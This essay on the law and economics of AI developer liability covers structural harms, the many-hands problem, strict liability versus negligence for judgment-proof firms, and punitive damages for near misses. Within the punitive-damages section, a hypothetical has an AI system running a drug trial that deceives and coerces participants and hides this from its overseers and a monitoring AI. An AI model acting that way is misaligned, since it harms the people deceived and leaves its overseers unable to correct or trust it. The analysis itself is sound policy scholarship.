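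Suppose a firm replaces its accountants with an AI system that does better work for less money. It breaks no law, its customers benefit, and a competitor that kept its accountants would lose business. If nearly every employer does the same with nearly every job, most people lose both their income and their bargaining power. Governments would then get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies. Like some governments that rely on oil revenue, they would have less reason to listen to their citizens. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Welfare payments would support people but leave them dependent on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. If people permanently lost control in this way, they would have no obvious defendant to sue, because no single employer's decision would have caused the loss.

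Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both scenarios for including the forces that make matters worse but not those that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs and influence are likely to organise and protest, and such resistance has reversed many trends in the past. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that AI could weaken resistance because a strike has little force against an employer that does not need workers. That would be true near the end of the process, but early on people would still have votes and jobs, and a slow change would give them time to use both. Jedlička's criticism gives reason to think the worst outcome is less likely, but it does not show that careful conduct by each firm would be enough to prevent it, because in his account people stop the process by acting together.

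There is still little evidence of structural harm from AI. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,000 tools made for AI agents, calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, but reports that the effects on employment, education and the way people think are still emerging. Evidence would be scarce at this stage whether structural harm builds up slowly or never occurs, so numerical estimates of these risks are mostly guesswork.

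### Systems that are safe on their own

Harm from interacting AI systems is easier to test. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Drivers should move right for an ambulance under the American rules and left under the Indian ones. When an ambulance came up behind the two models on a simulated two-lane road, they blocked its path in 31 of 40 runs, often because they disagreed about which side to move to. Two copies without this training blocked it in only 2 of 40.

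The experiment was simple and its models are long out of date, so it does not show how real self-driving cars would behave. But a developer that had tested either model alone, or with copies of itself, could have missed the problem. Developers would have to test their systems together to find such faults, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this. Separate testing can also miss deliberate harm, because an attacker can split a cyberattack into steps and give them to different models, none of which appears dangerous by itself.

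Joint and several liability partly addresses this problem. It lets a victim collect full damages from any one of several liable parties and leaves those parties to divide the cost among themselves, so the victim doesn't have to work out each company's share. But it applies only if someone is liable. Under negligence law, if neither developer could reasonably have expected the two systems to clash, the ambulance patient's family might have no claim against either.

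### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

When many people contribute to a harm, each can say that their own part made no difference. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends a version of this argument in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He thinks that people have no moral obligation to avoid driving a petrol-hungry car for fun, because the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will be just as bad without it. Similarly, if everyone in an airport talks so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, one more person talking does no extra harm.

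Sinnott-Armstrong allows an exception. Suppose five people are pushing a car with someone inside over a cliff, and three would be enough. He counts a sixth person who joins in as a cause of the death, because they intend harm and are doing something unusual. In notes on *It's Not My Fault*, a lecturer objects that intention should not matter so much, since someone who joined in for the exercise, knowing what would happen, would be responsible too.

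A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe is in much the same position as the Sunday driver, but leading AI developers are not, because there are few of them and each adds substantially to the risk. If one of the five companies in the earlier calculation stopped work and nobody replaced it, the ten-year risk would fall from 39.5% to 33.1%. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, this would prevent about 64,000 deaths on average.

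Developers usually answer that if they stopped, someone would replace them. The strength of this answer depends on how likely a replacement is and how much risk it would run. If a new company immediately took over with the same 1% risk, stopping would achieve nothing. If there were only an even chance of such a replacement, stopping would achieve half as much as it would with no replacement. If the new company ran a 2% risk, the total risk over ten years would rise to 45.3%, and it would have been better for the original company to stay.

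A careful developer can therefore have a good reason to continue, but it needs evidence that it is more careful than whoever would take its place. The argument is also weaker for a company at the front of the field, because if its releases help others catch up, as in Weil's example, it can't assume that they would have advanced just as fast without it. An engineer thinking of resigning from an AI company faces the same questions on a smaller scale.

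Kagan (2011) replies instead that a small chance of making a big difference can matter as much as the certainty of making a small one. *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), a blog post on Kagan's paper, gives the example of a shop that orders *N* more chickens each time it has sold *N*. A customer who buys one has a 1 in *N* chance of triggering an order for *N* chickens, so on average each purchase leads the shop to order one more chicken. Similarly, a company that cuts its tests may usually have no effect on its rivals, but it might be the one that persuades all of them to follow.

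Budolfson (2018) disputes this kind of reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. The reply clearly fails in some cases. A shop that throws away unsold chickens may order the same number whatever one customer does, and a small start-up that uses an old model can be fairly sure that it has no effect on the race. The chance of making a difference has to be estimated case by case, and for the few companies that lead the field it is almost certainly not close to zero.

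Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, concludes that an act with no noticeable effect can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In an example that the New Statesman retells, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and the victims end up in agony. Sinnott-Armstrong rejects principles of this sort, arguing that they assume what they are supposed to prove.

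The torturers are easy to condemn because they have no good reason to press the button. AI developers produce medicines and software as well as risks, so the fact that they endanger people as a group does not show that any one of them should stop. Parfit's example still shows that "I made no difference" is a poor defence when everyone in the group relies on it. If all five companies say that someone else would build the technology, each may be right, but only because the other four are saying the same.

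### A shared duty to change the structure

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known reply to this problem, mainly with sweatshops in mind. Someone who buys a cheap shirt has not caused the low wages of the people who made it, and it would be odd to find the buyer guilty of anything. But the shopper, the retailer and the factory owner all help to keep the system going, so Young held that they share a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns the future and does not depend on past blame, and people can meet it only by acting with others. It is greater for those who have more power, benefit more or can organise more easily. *Individual Obligations, Climate Change, and Shared Responsibility* likewise finds that the usual method of basing what people owe on what they caused fits climate change badly.

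This view would require Alder to try to change the conditions under which it competes, not to test fully on its own and lose most of its market. Alder could tell the government that it would accept a rule requiring six months of tests from every company, and stop lobbying against such rules. It could also let outsiders check its tests, and offer to test fully for as long as Birch did. Competition law may forbid rivals from making such agreements, so the government might need to grant an exemption, which Weil suggests as one way to make a race less intense.

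For companies whose agents are likely to interact, the duty would include testing those agents together and sharing safety research, which companies have too little reason to fund because their rivals can use it for free. It is less clear what an employer that replaces its staff with AI should do, since keeping one team of accountants would not preserve anyone's bargaining power. The employer could at least report how many of its important decisions it leaves to AI, which is one of the things Kulveit and colleagues want to measure so that people can see whether they are losing influence.

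Governments would have to do much of the work of preventing these harms. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, a common rule needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to set limits, a technical means of checking compliance and enough political power to punish violators. This is hardest between countries, because they have no authority above them, but they have managed it before, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

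Ordinary users have a smaller role. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people have no duty to give up the Sunday drive but do have a duty to make their governments act on climate change. The lecturer questions this in the notes, because if one drive makes no difference, one letter to a politician presumably makes none either. This objection holds for a single user, but not for a company that employs lobbyists and helps to write technical standards.

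A shared duty is also easy to leave to others, which brings back the problem of many hands. Young's account makes this worse if it rules out blame altogether, because a company has little reason to carry out a duty that nobody can blame it for neglecting. But a more specific duty can allow blame. If Alder calls for common rules in public and lobbies against them in private, people can blame it for that, even if they can't blame it for the race.

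## The economic theory of liability and its limits for very large harms

Alder and Birch, the two companies in the race, would both have tested fully if each had expected to pay more than $2 billion extra for cutting its tests. Economists have worked out when liability changes behaviour in this way, and why it has less effect on a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for.

### How liability makes a company careful

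Precautions cost money, and so do accidents. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, an encyclopedia entry, sets out the standard model. A company spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as the company spends more, and an accident does harm worth h. On average, the activity costs society

x + p(x)h

Society does best when this sum is as small as possible. The company should therefore keep spending on care as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

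Without liability, a company pays for care while its victims bear the harm, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on care. Customers who understand the danger may pay less for a risky product, but strangers can't put this pressure on the company. Strict liability corrects this externality by making the company pay for the harm it causes. The company then bears the cost of both care and harm, so self-interest leads it to choose the level of care that minimizes the total cost to society. A court needs to know only how much harm the company caused, and nobody has to tell the company which precautions to take.

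Under a negligence rule, the court works out the best level of care and treats it as the standard. A company pays for the harm it causes only if it falls short of that standard. Meeting the standard is cheaper, so the company takes the same care as under strict liability. But negligence, unlike strict liability, requires the court to know what the right precautions were and whether the company took them.

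As Shavell (1980) argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the two rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. Careful drivers still cause some accidents, but under negligence they don't pay for the harm, so they drive more than they would under strict liability. Similarly, a developer that meets the negligence standard with every model has no reason to train fewer models. Courts could in principle include the amount of activity in the standard of care, but they rarely have the information to do so.

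### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. It may build the plant only because it could never lose more than the $100 million, and it may then spend too little on safety. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If its assets are A, under strict liability it minimises

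x + p(x)·min(h, A)

where min(h, A) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If the company can pay for all the harm, this is the same as society's sum. Otherwise the company behaves as if the accident would do only A of harm.

Suppose an AI developer with $300 billion in assets could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall by $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its price to society. The table shows the expected costs in billions of dollars.

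| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Developer under strict liability, if it could pay for everything | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Developer with $300 billion, under strict liability | 3 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Developer with $300 billion, under negligence | 3 | 2 |

Under strict liability, the developer declines the $2 billion precaution. A catastrophe would cost it $300 billion, not $1 trillion, so halving the chance of one reduces its expected liability by only $1.5 billion. Under negligence, it takes the precaution, because a careful developer owes nothing and so avoids the full $3 billion of expected liability. More generally, Shavell thinks negligence works better than strict liability for judgment-proof companies because taking care frees them from liability altogether, rather than only making it less likely.

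Negligence has its limits too. The developer would need assets of more than $400 billion to take the precaution under strict liability and more than $200 billion to take it under negligence, so a developer with $100 billion would not take it under either rule. The developer's spending also stops rising with the size of the harm. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, halving its probability would be worth up to $50 billion. But a developer with $300 billion would pay no more than $1.5 billion to do so under strict liability, or $3 billion under negligence.

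Strict liability also gives a judgment-proof developer no reason to make a catastrophe smaller. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Since the developer would lose everything in either disaster, strict liability gives it no reason to forgo the extra profit. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by choosing the safer release, because a jury could find that it had taken enough care.

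Under either rule, the developer may release a model that it should not release at all. Even with the precaution, the release in the worked example costs society $7 billion on average. Leaving aside benefits to other people, the developer should release the model only if it is worth more than that to the developer. But under negligence, the developer would take the precaution and release any model worth more than $2 billion to it. Under strict liability, it would skip the precaution and release any model worth more than $3 billion to it.

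Competition adds to the problem. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that AI companies spend too little on safety partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe and partly because the first to release a powerful model may gain so much. Suppose that Alder gains $2 billion by cutting its tests, but doing so raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If Alder has $100 billion, the cut adds at most $1 billion to its expected liability, which is less than it gains. Liability would stop the race only if both companies had more than $200 billion.

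### What the court would have to know

A negligence rule works in the example only if the court can recognise carelessness. The court would have to know that the precaution existed, what it cost, roughly how much safer it made the model, and that the developer had not taken it. The figures need not be exact. A $2 billion precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth taking if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, so the court could underestimate the precaution's effect by half and still reach the right verdict. But for a disaster that has never happened, estimates might differ by a factor of 100.

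Secrecy makes the court's task harder. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that outsiders often can't check whether developers' reported safety measures do much to reduce the main risks. It also argues that voluntary safety standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable. A detailed standard would help a court, but if it left out the $2 billion precaution, the developer would have a good defence for leaving it out too.

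The developer also has to expect the court to judge correctly whether it was careful. Even if it were sure of winning when careful, it would take the precaution only if it thought it had more than a two in three chance of losing when careless. Jurors may make the opposite mistake and assume, after a trillion-dollar disaster, that whoever built the system must have been careless. A developer that expected to lose whether or not it was careful would face the same costs as under strict liability, and would not take the precaution.

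The $3 billion figure also assumes that a careless developer pays for any catastrophe, including one that would have happened even if it had been careful. *Insolvency and Biased Standards* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2009) gives the example of a cricket ground owner who must put up a ten-foot fence but builds one of only nine feet. The low fence is to blame if a ball crosses at nine and a half feet and hits someone, but the owner should not have to pay if the ball crosses at eleven feet, because a proper fence would not have stopped it.

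In the worked example, the precaution would prevent half of all catastrophes. If a court could tell which catastrophes it would have prevented, a careless developer would expect to pay only $1.5 billion, so it would decline the precaution under negligence as well. If the court could not tell, it might be even more lenient, because victims usually have to show that carelessness more likely than not caused their injury, and a probability of exactly one half does not meet that standard.

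Stremitzer and Tabbach say that in practice courts often award full damages once victims show that carelessness increased the risk. The two scholars would prefer damages proportional to the chance that carelessness caused the harm. Here that would be $500 billion, half of $1 trillion. This is still more than the developer owns, so it would again expect to lose $3 billion if it was careless, and would take the precaution.

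Not all economists agree that negligence works better than strict liability for judgment-proof companies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute this for most cases. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking can reverse when care costs money, which Shavell's model leaves out for simplicity. Money spent on care is no longer available to victims, so a company near bankruptcy partly pays for its precautions with money it might have lost anyway. In the worked example, this saves the developer only about $10 million and changes neither decision. Uncertainty about what a court could know is a much bigger problem.

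### How much a developer could pay

Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. A developer with $300 billion in assets could pay for the hurricane damage, but the cost of the pandemic was more than 50 times the developer's assets.

Few companies could pay even for the damage from Hurricane Katrina out of what they earn. For an AI developer with annual revenue of $70 billion, that damage would equal almost two years of revenue, and the cost of COVID-19 to the United States would equal nearly 230 years. If the developer went bankrupt while it still owed money for computing, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever was left.

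Shareholders can lose the value of their shares as well as the company's income. For an AI company, much of that value depends on expected future profits. The prospect of losing it gives the owners a reason to be careful, but the shares would provide little compensation for victims if the catastrophe ended those profits. Liability may also add little incentive if customers and governments would abandon the company after a catastrophe, because its owners would already expect to lose nearly everything, whether or not anyone sued.

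Insurance is the usual way for a company to cover a loss larger than its assets, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If a $1 trillion loss had a 1% chance of occurring, a fair premium to cover it would be $10 billion, of which $7 billion would pay for losses that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may exclude some companies that should be allowed to operate. Governments can sometimes act as insurers themselves, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that they too would be judgment-proof if humanity's existence were at stake.

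### Choosing between liability and regulation

The main alternative to liability is for a regulator to require precautions before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four things that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

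Liability has the advantage over regulation when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, as AI developers usually do. Regulators may also be slow to update their rules. Friedman gives the example of a rule requiring safety audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models once they became just as dangerous.

But developers' knowledge is useful only if they look for dangers and take what they find seriously, and liability may discourage them from looking. Ramakrishnan calls liability "perverse" in this respect, since society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company may avoid investigating or recording a danger because the record could later help victims prove negligence. The parcel company's supplier of AI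 agents had published a warning about its product, but under a negligence rule the supplier's lawyers might have advised it not to run the tests.

Optimism about the risk is another problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Franzoni (2021) shows in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* that under strict liability, a company's level of care depends on its own estimate of the risk. If the company is more optimistic than its victims, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages greater than the harm. The higher damages would have no effect on a developer whose liability already exceeds its assets. In the worked example, a negligence rule doesn't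 help either if the developer puts the chance of catastrophe without the precaution at 0.5%, because it then expects only $1.5 billion of liability and declines to take the precaution.

Judged by the developer's ability to pay, regulation is clearly better than liability for catastrophes. The developer in the example would take the precaution if it were certain to be fined a little over $2 billion for leaving it out, and it could easily afford that fine. A regulator could also block the model's release. But Shavell's 1986 article notes a weakness that safety rules share with negligence. A company that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of a risky activity. A regulator that decides whether to allow each release could take that harm into account.

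The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. When harm is spread across many people or several countries, few victims may find it worth suing, and damage to elections or public debate may not count as a legal injury at all. Such harms are closer to systemic risk than to catastrophe. For smaller harms, courts could make up for some of the missing lawsuits by awarding higher damages. If victims succeed in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm give the developer the right incentive. Raising damages wouldn't help with a catastrophe, because the developer couldn't pay even the original award.

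Investigators would try much harder to trace the source of a catastrophe than of a stolen password, so they would be more likely to identify the developer. But the developer might still avoid paying. van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or bad for society, and Weil adds that the courts might no longer be working. If the developer in the example thought it had an even chance of not paying for such reasons, its expected liability under negligence would fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, and it would not take the precaution.

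Liability is often cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas regulators have to inspect companies that may never cause harm. Each lawsuit is expensive, however. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Inspecting every pharmacy that uses a chatbot would be wasteful, but only a few companies develop the most powerful models, and inspecting them would cost very little compared with the $5 billion of expected harm that one precaution prevents in the example.

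Most of Shavell's conditions favor liability for the pharmacy chatbot. For a catastrophe, the main argument for liability is developers' better knowledge, which is less of an advantage if they are overconfident or avoid looking for danger. Shavell likewise concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liable companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

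### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Legal scholars disagree about whether regulation or liability should come first for AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they see tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives and a useful addition afterwards. Tort law already applies to AI companies, and courts can judge a new technology case by case without having to anticipate it. A company may also find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. Following regulations does not usually protect a company from being sued, so liability gives it a reason to do more than the regulations require.

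Weil puts liability at the centre because it deals directly with the externality. A tax is better for some other externalities, such as carbon dioxide emissions, because a tonne does roughly the same damage whoever emits it. But nobody can work out beforehand how much risk a particular decision by an AI company adds. Regulators still have to estimate that risk in advance to decide how strict to be, while a jury would estimate it later, when it could see how a system had failed.

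Weil also prefers strict liability to negligence. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide the difficult question of what reasonable care means for a new technology, and companies have a reason to invent better precautions. Under negligence, a company might need to take only established precautions, which may not be enough, since nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. The incentive to invent precautions is an advantage over both negligence and regulation, but in the worked example strict liability did not lead the developer to take even a precaution it already knew about.

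The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage work that mostly benefits other people. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages innovation and is a reason to set safety standards in advance. Weil replies that governments can subsidise useful research directly, without letting companies impose risks on other people. The worry about innovation is more convincing for harms that a company can pay for. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer in the example faces too little liability, because its expected liability is $3 billion for $10 billion of expected harm.

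The two sides are closer on catastrophes than this suggests. Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter harm that exceeds a company's assets, and would add compulsory insurance and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Weil admits that current American rules on punitive damages are an obstacle, and that compulsory insurance is partly a form of regulation. Neither side thinks existing liability law is enough, so they disagree mostly about which new laws to pass.

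Weil's plan also depends on warning shots, limited harms that reveal the risk of much larger ones. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. The plan would also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents did nothing to prevent large ones. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but the second seems quite likely for some risks. A check on drug interactions would make the pharmacy's chatbot safer without making the underlying model harder to steal. Weil accepts that AI companies may be unable to keep out hackers working for a government, however large their liability, and that they may need both security rules and direct help from their own governments.

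## Proposals to extend liability to catastrophes

A developer with $300 billion that risks doing $1 trillion of harm has little financial reason to care about the last $700 billion. Legal scholars have suggested that courts could charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe after a smaller accident, that its rivals could cover what it can't pay, or that an insurer or the state could collect the money before anything goes wrong.

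### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts sometimes award punitive damages in addition to compensation, to punish or deter. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes using them to make a company pay for a catastrophe that did not happen. Because nobody could collect the damages after a real catastrophe, courts would award them earlier, in a case where the company can still pay.

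Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each suffering $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.

The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so the companies responsible would owe $2 billion in punitive damages, which is $20 million for each participant and 200 times the compensation. Weil reasons that a system willing to deceive its overseers might have waited until it could do far more damage, and the people who released it could not have been sure that it would fail in such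 a limited way. Weil suggests putting part of the money into a fund for AI safety rather than giving it all to the participants.

Some injuries reveal more about the risk of catastrophe than others. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one victim should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected catastrophic harm, here $2 billion. CP is the victim's compensation and CT is the total ordinary harm, so CP / CT is the victim's share of it. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of this measure over all injuries. The measure is 1 if precautions that halve a type of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%.

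Suppose the system also makes arithmetic mistakes with doses, which injure another 100 people at $100,000 each. Deception has a measure of 1 and arithmetic has a measure of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $16.7 million and each victim of a dosing error about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it now goes to people harmed by deception, the fault that could lead to a catastrophe.

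### The limits on punitive damages

A punitive award of 200 times the compensation would probably not survive an appeal in the United States, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003). A jury had ordered an insurance company to pay $145 million in punitive damages for mistreating two customers, who received $1 million in compensation. The Court threw out the punitive award. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Where the compensation is already substantial, the limit may be as low as the compensation itself.

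If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the companies in the clinical-trial case would pay $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion. If punitive damages were equal to the compensation, the companies would pay $10 million, or 0.5%. For punitive damages to reach $2 billion without exceeding nine times the compensation, the trial would have had to cause about $222 million of harm, too much to count as a small accident.

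Another part of the same ruling may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio. The U.S. Supreme Court said that courts may not use punitive damages to settle "other parties' hypothetical claims", and almost all of Weil's $2 billion is for harm that might have happened to people who are not in court.

An earlier U.S. Supreme Court decision, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993), is more favourable. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on only $19,000 of actual harm, a ratio of 526 to 1. TXO, an energy company, had tried to cheat another firm out of oil and gas royalties, and the leading opinion took account of the millions of dollars at stake. By the victim's estimates of the income from the wells, the royalties would have been worth roughly $5 million to $8 million, so the award was at most about twice the potential loss. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*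 quotes the opinion's example of a man who fires a gun wildly into a crowd and by chance breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

The gunman's case resembles the near miss that Weil has in mind, but the gunman was reckless and the energy company acted in bad faith. In the energy company's case, the potential loss also fell on the firm that sued, not on the rest of the world.

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil wants courts to be able to award them even when nobody was careless. Some developers might meet the existing test. Ramakrishnan thinks a company would expose itself to punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then argued that it had no way to reduce the danger. It would be harder to win punitive damages from a company that honestly believed its model was safe.

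Weil acknowledges that this rule would be hard to change. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil points out that the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar case for reforming punitive damages long ago and courts did not follow it. State legislatures could drop the requirement of recklessness, but when they change liability law they almost always make it harder to sue. A statute would help with one constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court wants companies to have fair warning of how large a penalty they face, but it would not clearly solve the problem of claims by people outside the case.

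Victims must also win ordinary compensation before they can ask for punitive damages. Weil doubts that negligence law would let enough of them win, because courts might consider only how carefully a developer tested a system, not whether the developer should have built it. Weil would therefore treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that carries strict liability because such activities remain risky even when people take care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has written this proposal into a model bill for American states.

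Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could judge the release of a dangerous model the same way.

### Whether a warning would come first

Even if the law changed, punitive damages would still depend on the prospect of warning shots. Weil notes that none has to happen, as long as developers think one is likely and expect to pay for it.

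The chance of a near miss does not have to be very high to change a developer's decision. Under strict liability, the developer with $300 billion declines the $2 billion precaution, because halving the 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe reduces its expected liability by only $1.5 billion. If a near miss would lead a jury to charge it for the whole risk, which is $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, the precaution saves an expected further q × $5 billion, where q is the chance of a near miss. The developer would then take the precaution if q was above 10%.

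The developer would still face too little liability if near misses were unlikely. If the accident in the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of happening, the companies would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the expected catastrophic harm. The jury would have to award $20 billion, or 2,000 times the compensation, to make up the difference. Weil's formula could produce that figure if CT meant the ordinary harm that the companies should have expected beforehand, which would be $1 million. But the post suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which gives an award of only $2 billion. If the chance of such an accident were below about 0.67%, even a developer with $300 billion could not pay a large enough award.

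The likelihood of near misses depends on how AI systems fail. Weil expects some systems to reveal bad behaviour early because they have narrow goals, care only about the near future or try to seize control and fail. The break-ins of July 2026 might be such a warning. Filan worries about a system capable enough that it either behaves well or does serious harm without getting caught. Weil accepts that liability would protect too little against such a system and that other policies would be needed.

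The plan could also lead companies to prevent the warning incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the companies running the trial could pay $50 million for a monitor that blocks every lie to a participant but doesn't change the system's tendency to deceive. They would avoid $2.01 billion in damages, but the chance of a catastrophe would still be 0.2%.

Weil designed the formula partly to prevent this. If the monitor stopped 90 of the 100 injuries, the remaining ten victims would share the full $2 billion, so the companies would save only on compensation. But if it stopped all 100, there would be no victims to sue them. The companies therefore have the strongest incentive to remove the last visible sign of a problem, which regulators and other developers would most need to see. Chen reaches a related result in an economic model of AI products. In the model, making companies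 pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy, but liability can't produce the ideal amount of research on extreme risks. Regulation may do better there.

### What a jury could estimate

To award $2 billion in punitive damages in the clinical-trial case, the jury has to find that the risk was 0.2%. If it finds a risk of 0.02% instead, the damages fall to $200 million.

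Weil suggests that experts break the risk into separate routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system was capable of following it, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. If there was a 10% chance that the system was capable of an attack, and a 2% chance that it would carry one out if it was, the risk from that route is 0.2%. The sum of the risks from each route is a minimum, since the experts may have missed some routes. The jury should use only what a reasonable person would have estimated when the companies released the system, given what the companies knew or should have known. Experts can use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but they should not treat a route as more likely because the accident happened.

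Trout expects juries' estimates to be inconsistent and to ignore much of the available information. If awards vary widely for reasons unrelated to safety, companies may gain more by spending on better lawyers than on better systems. Weil replies that juries need not be accurate in each case, provided that they are right on average. Errors could average out over hundreds of cases, but with only one or two near misses, a developer might see little connection between its precautions and what it would pay. Regulators would also have little evidence to go on, however, and would have to make their judgments earlier.

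The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler rule that would leave juries less discretion. Damages would rise with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that the items are not all yes-or-no questions and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. A legislature could still choose a rough formula over a better one that juries can't apply, and Weil is open to this if someone finds a good enough formula.

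Large awards could give developers more reason not to test for danger, though Weil's standard partly addresses this by also covering what the company should have known. Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer that has caused a harm it can't pay for may "gamble for resurrection" while the case is in court, taking more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A company trying to build powerful AI before its rivals could take more risks just by working faster.

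Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider more direct penalties. A developer found liable could owe extra damages if it had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors and officers could be personally liable if it had hired no such experts, or if it had left out a precaution used by a comparable company and the omission might have caused the disaster. Directors could never pay for a catastrophe, but the threat of losing their own homes and savings might influence them more than the threat of losing the company's money. Juries could also judge these failures without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any such change would be enough without regulation.

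### Making rivals pay

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI company caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, its competitors would cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on US state guaranty funds, which cover claims when an insurance company fails. Each competitor's share would depend on how risky it was, as estimated by a formula from figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

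The effect on safety is less direct than it may seem. Suppose that five developers each have $300 billion, and that each could spend $2 billion to cut its chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. If one of them causes a catastrophe, the other four must pay the remaining $700 billion, or $175 billion each if they share it equally. The table shows each developer's expected payment under strict liability, in billions of dollars.

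| | Nobody takes the precaution | Everybody takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own precaution | 0 | 2 |
| A catastrophe it causes | 3 | 1.5 |
| Its share of catastrophes caused by the other four | 7 | 3.5 |
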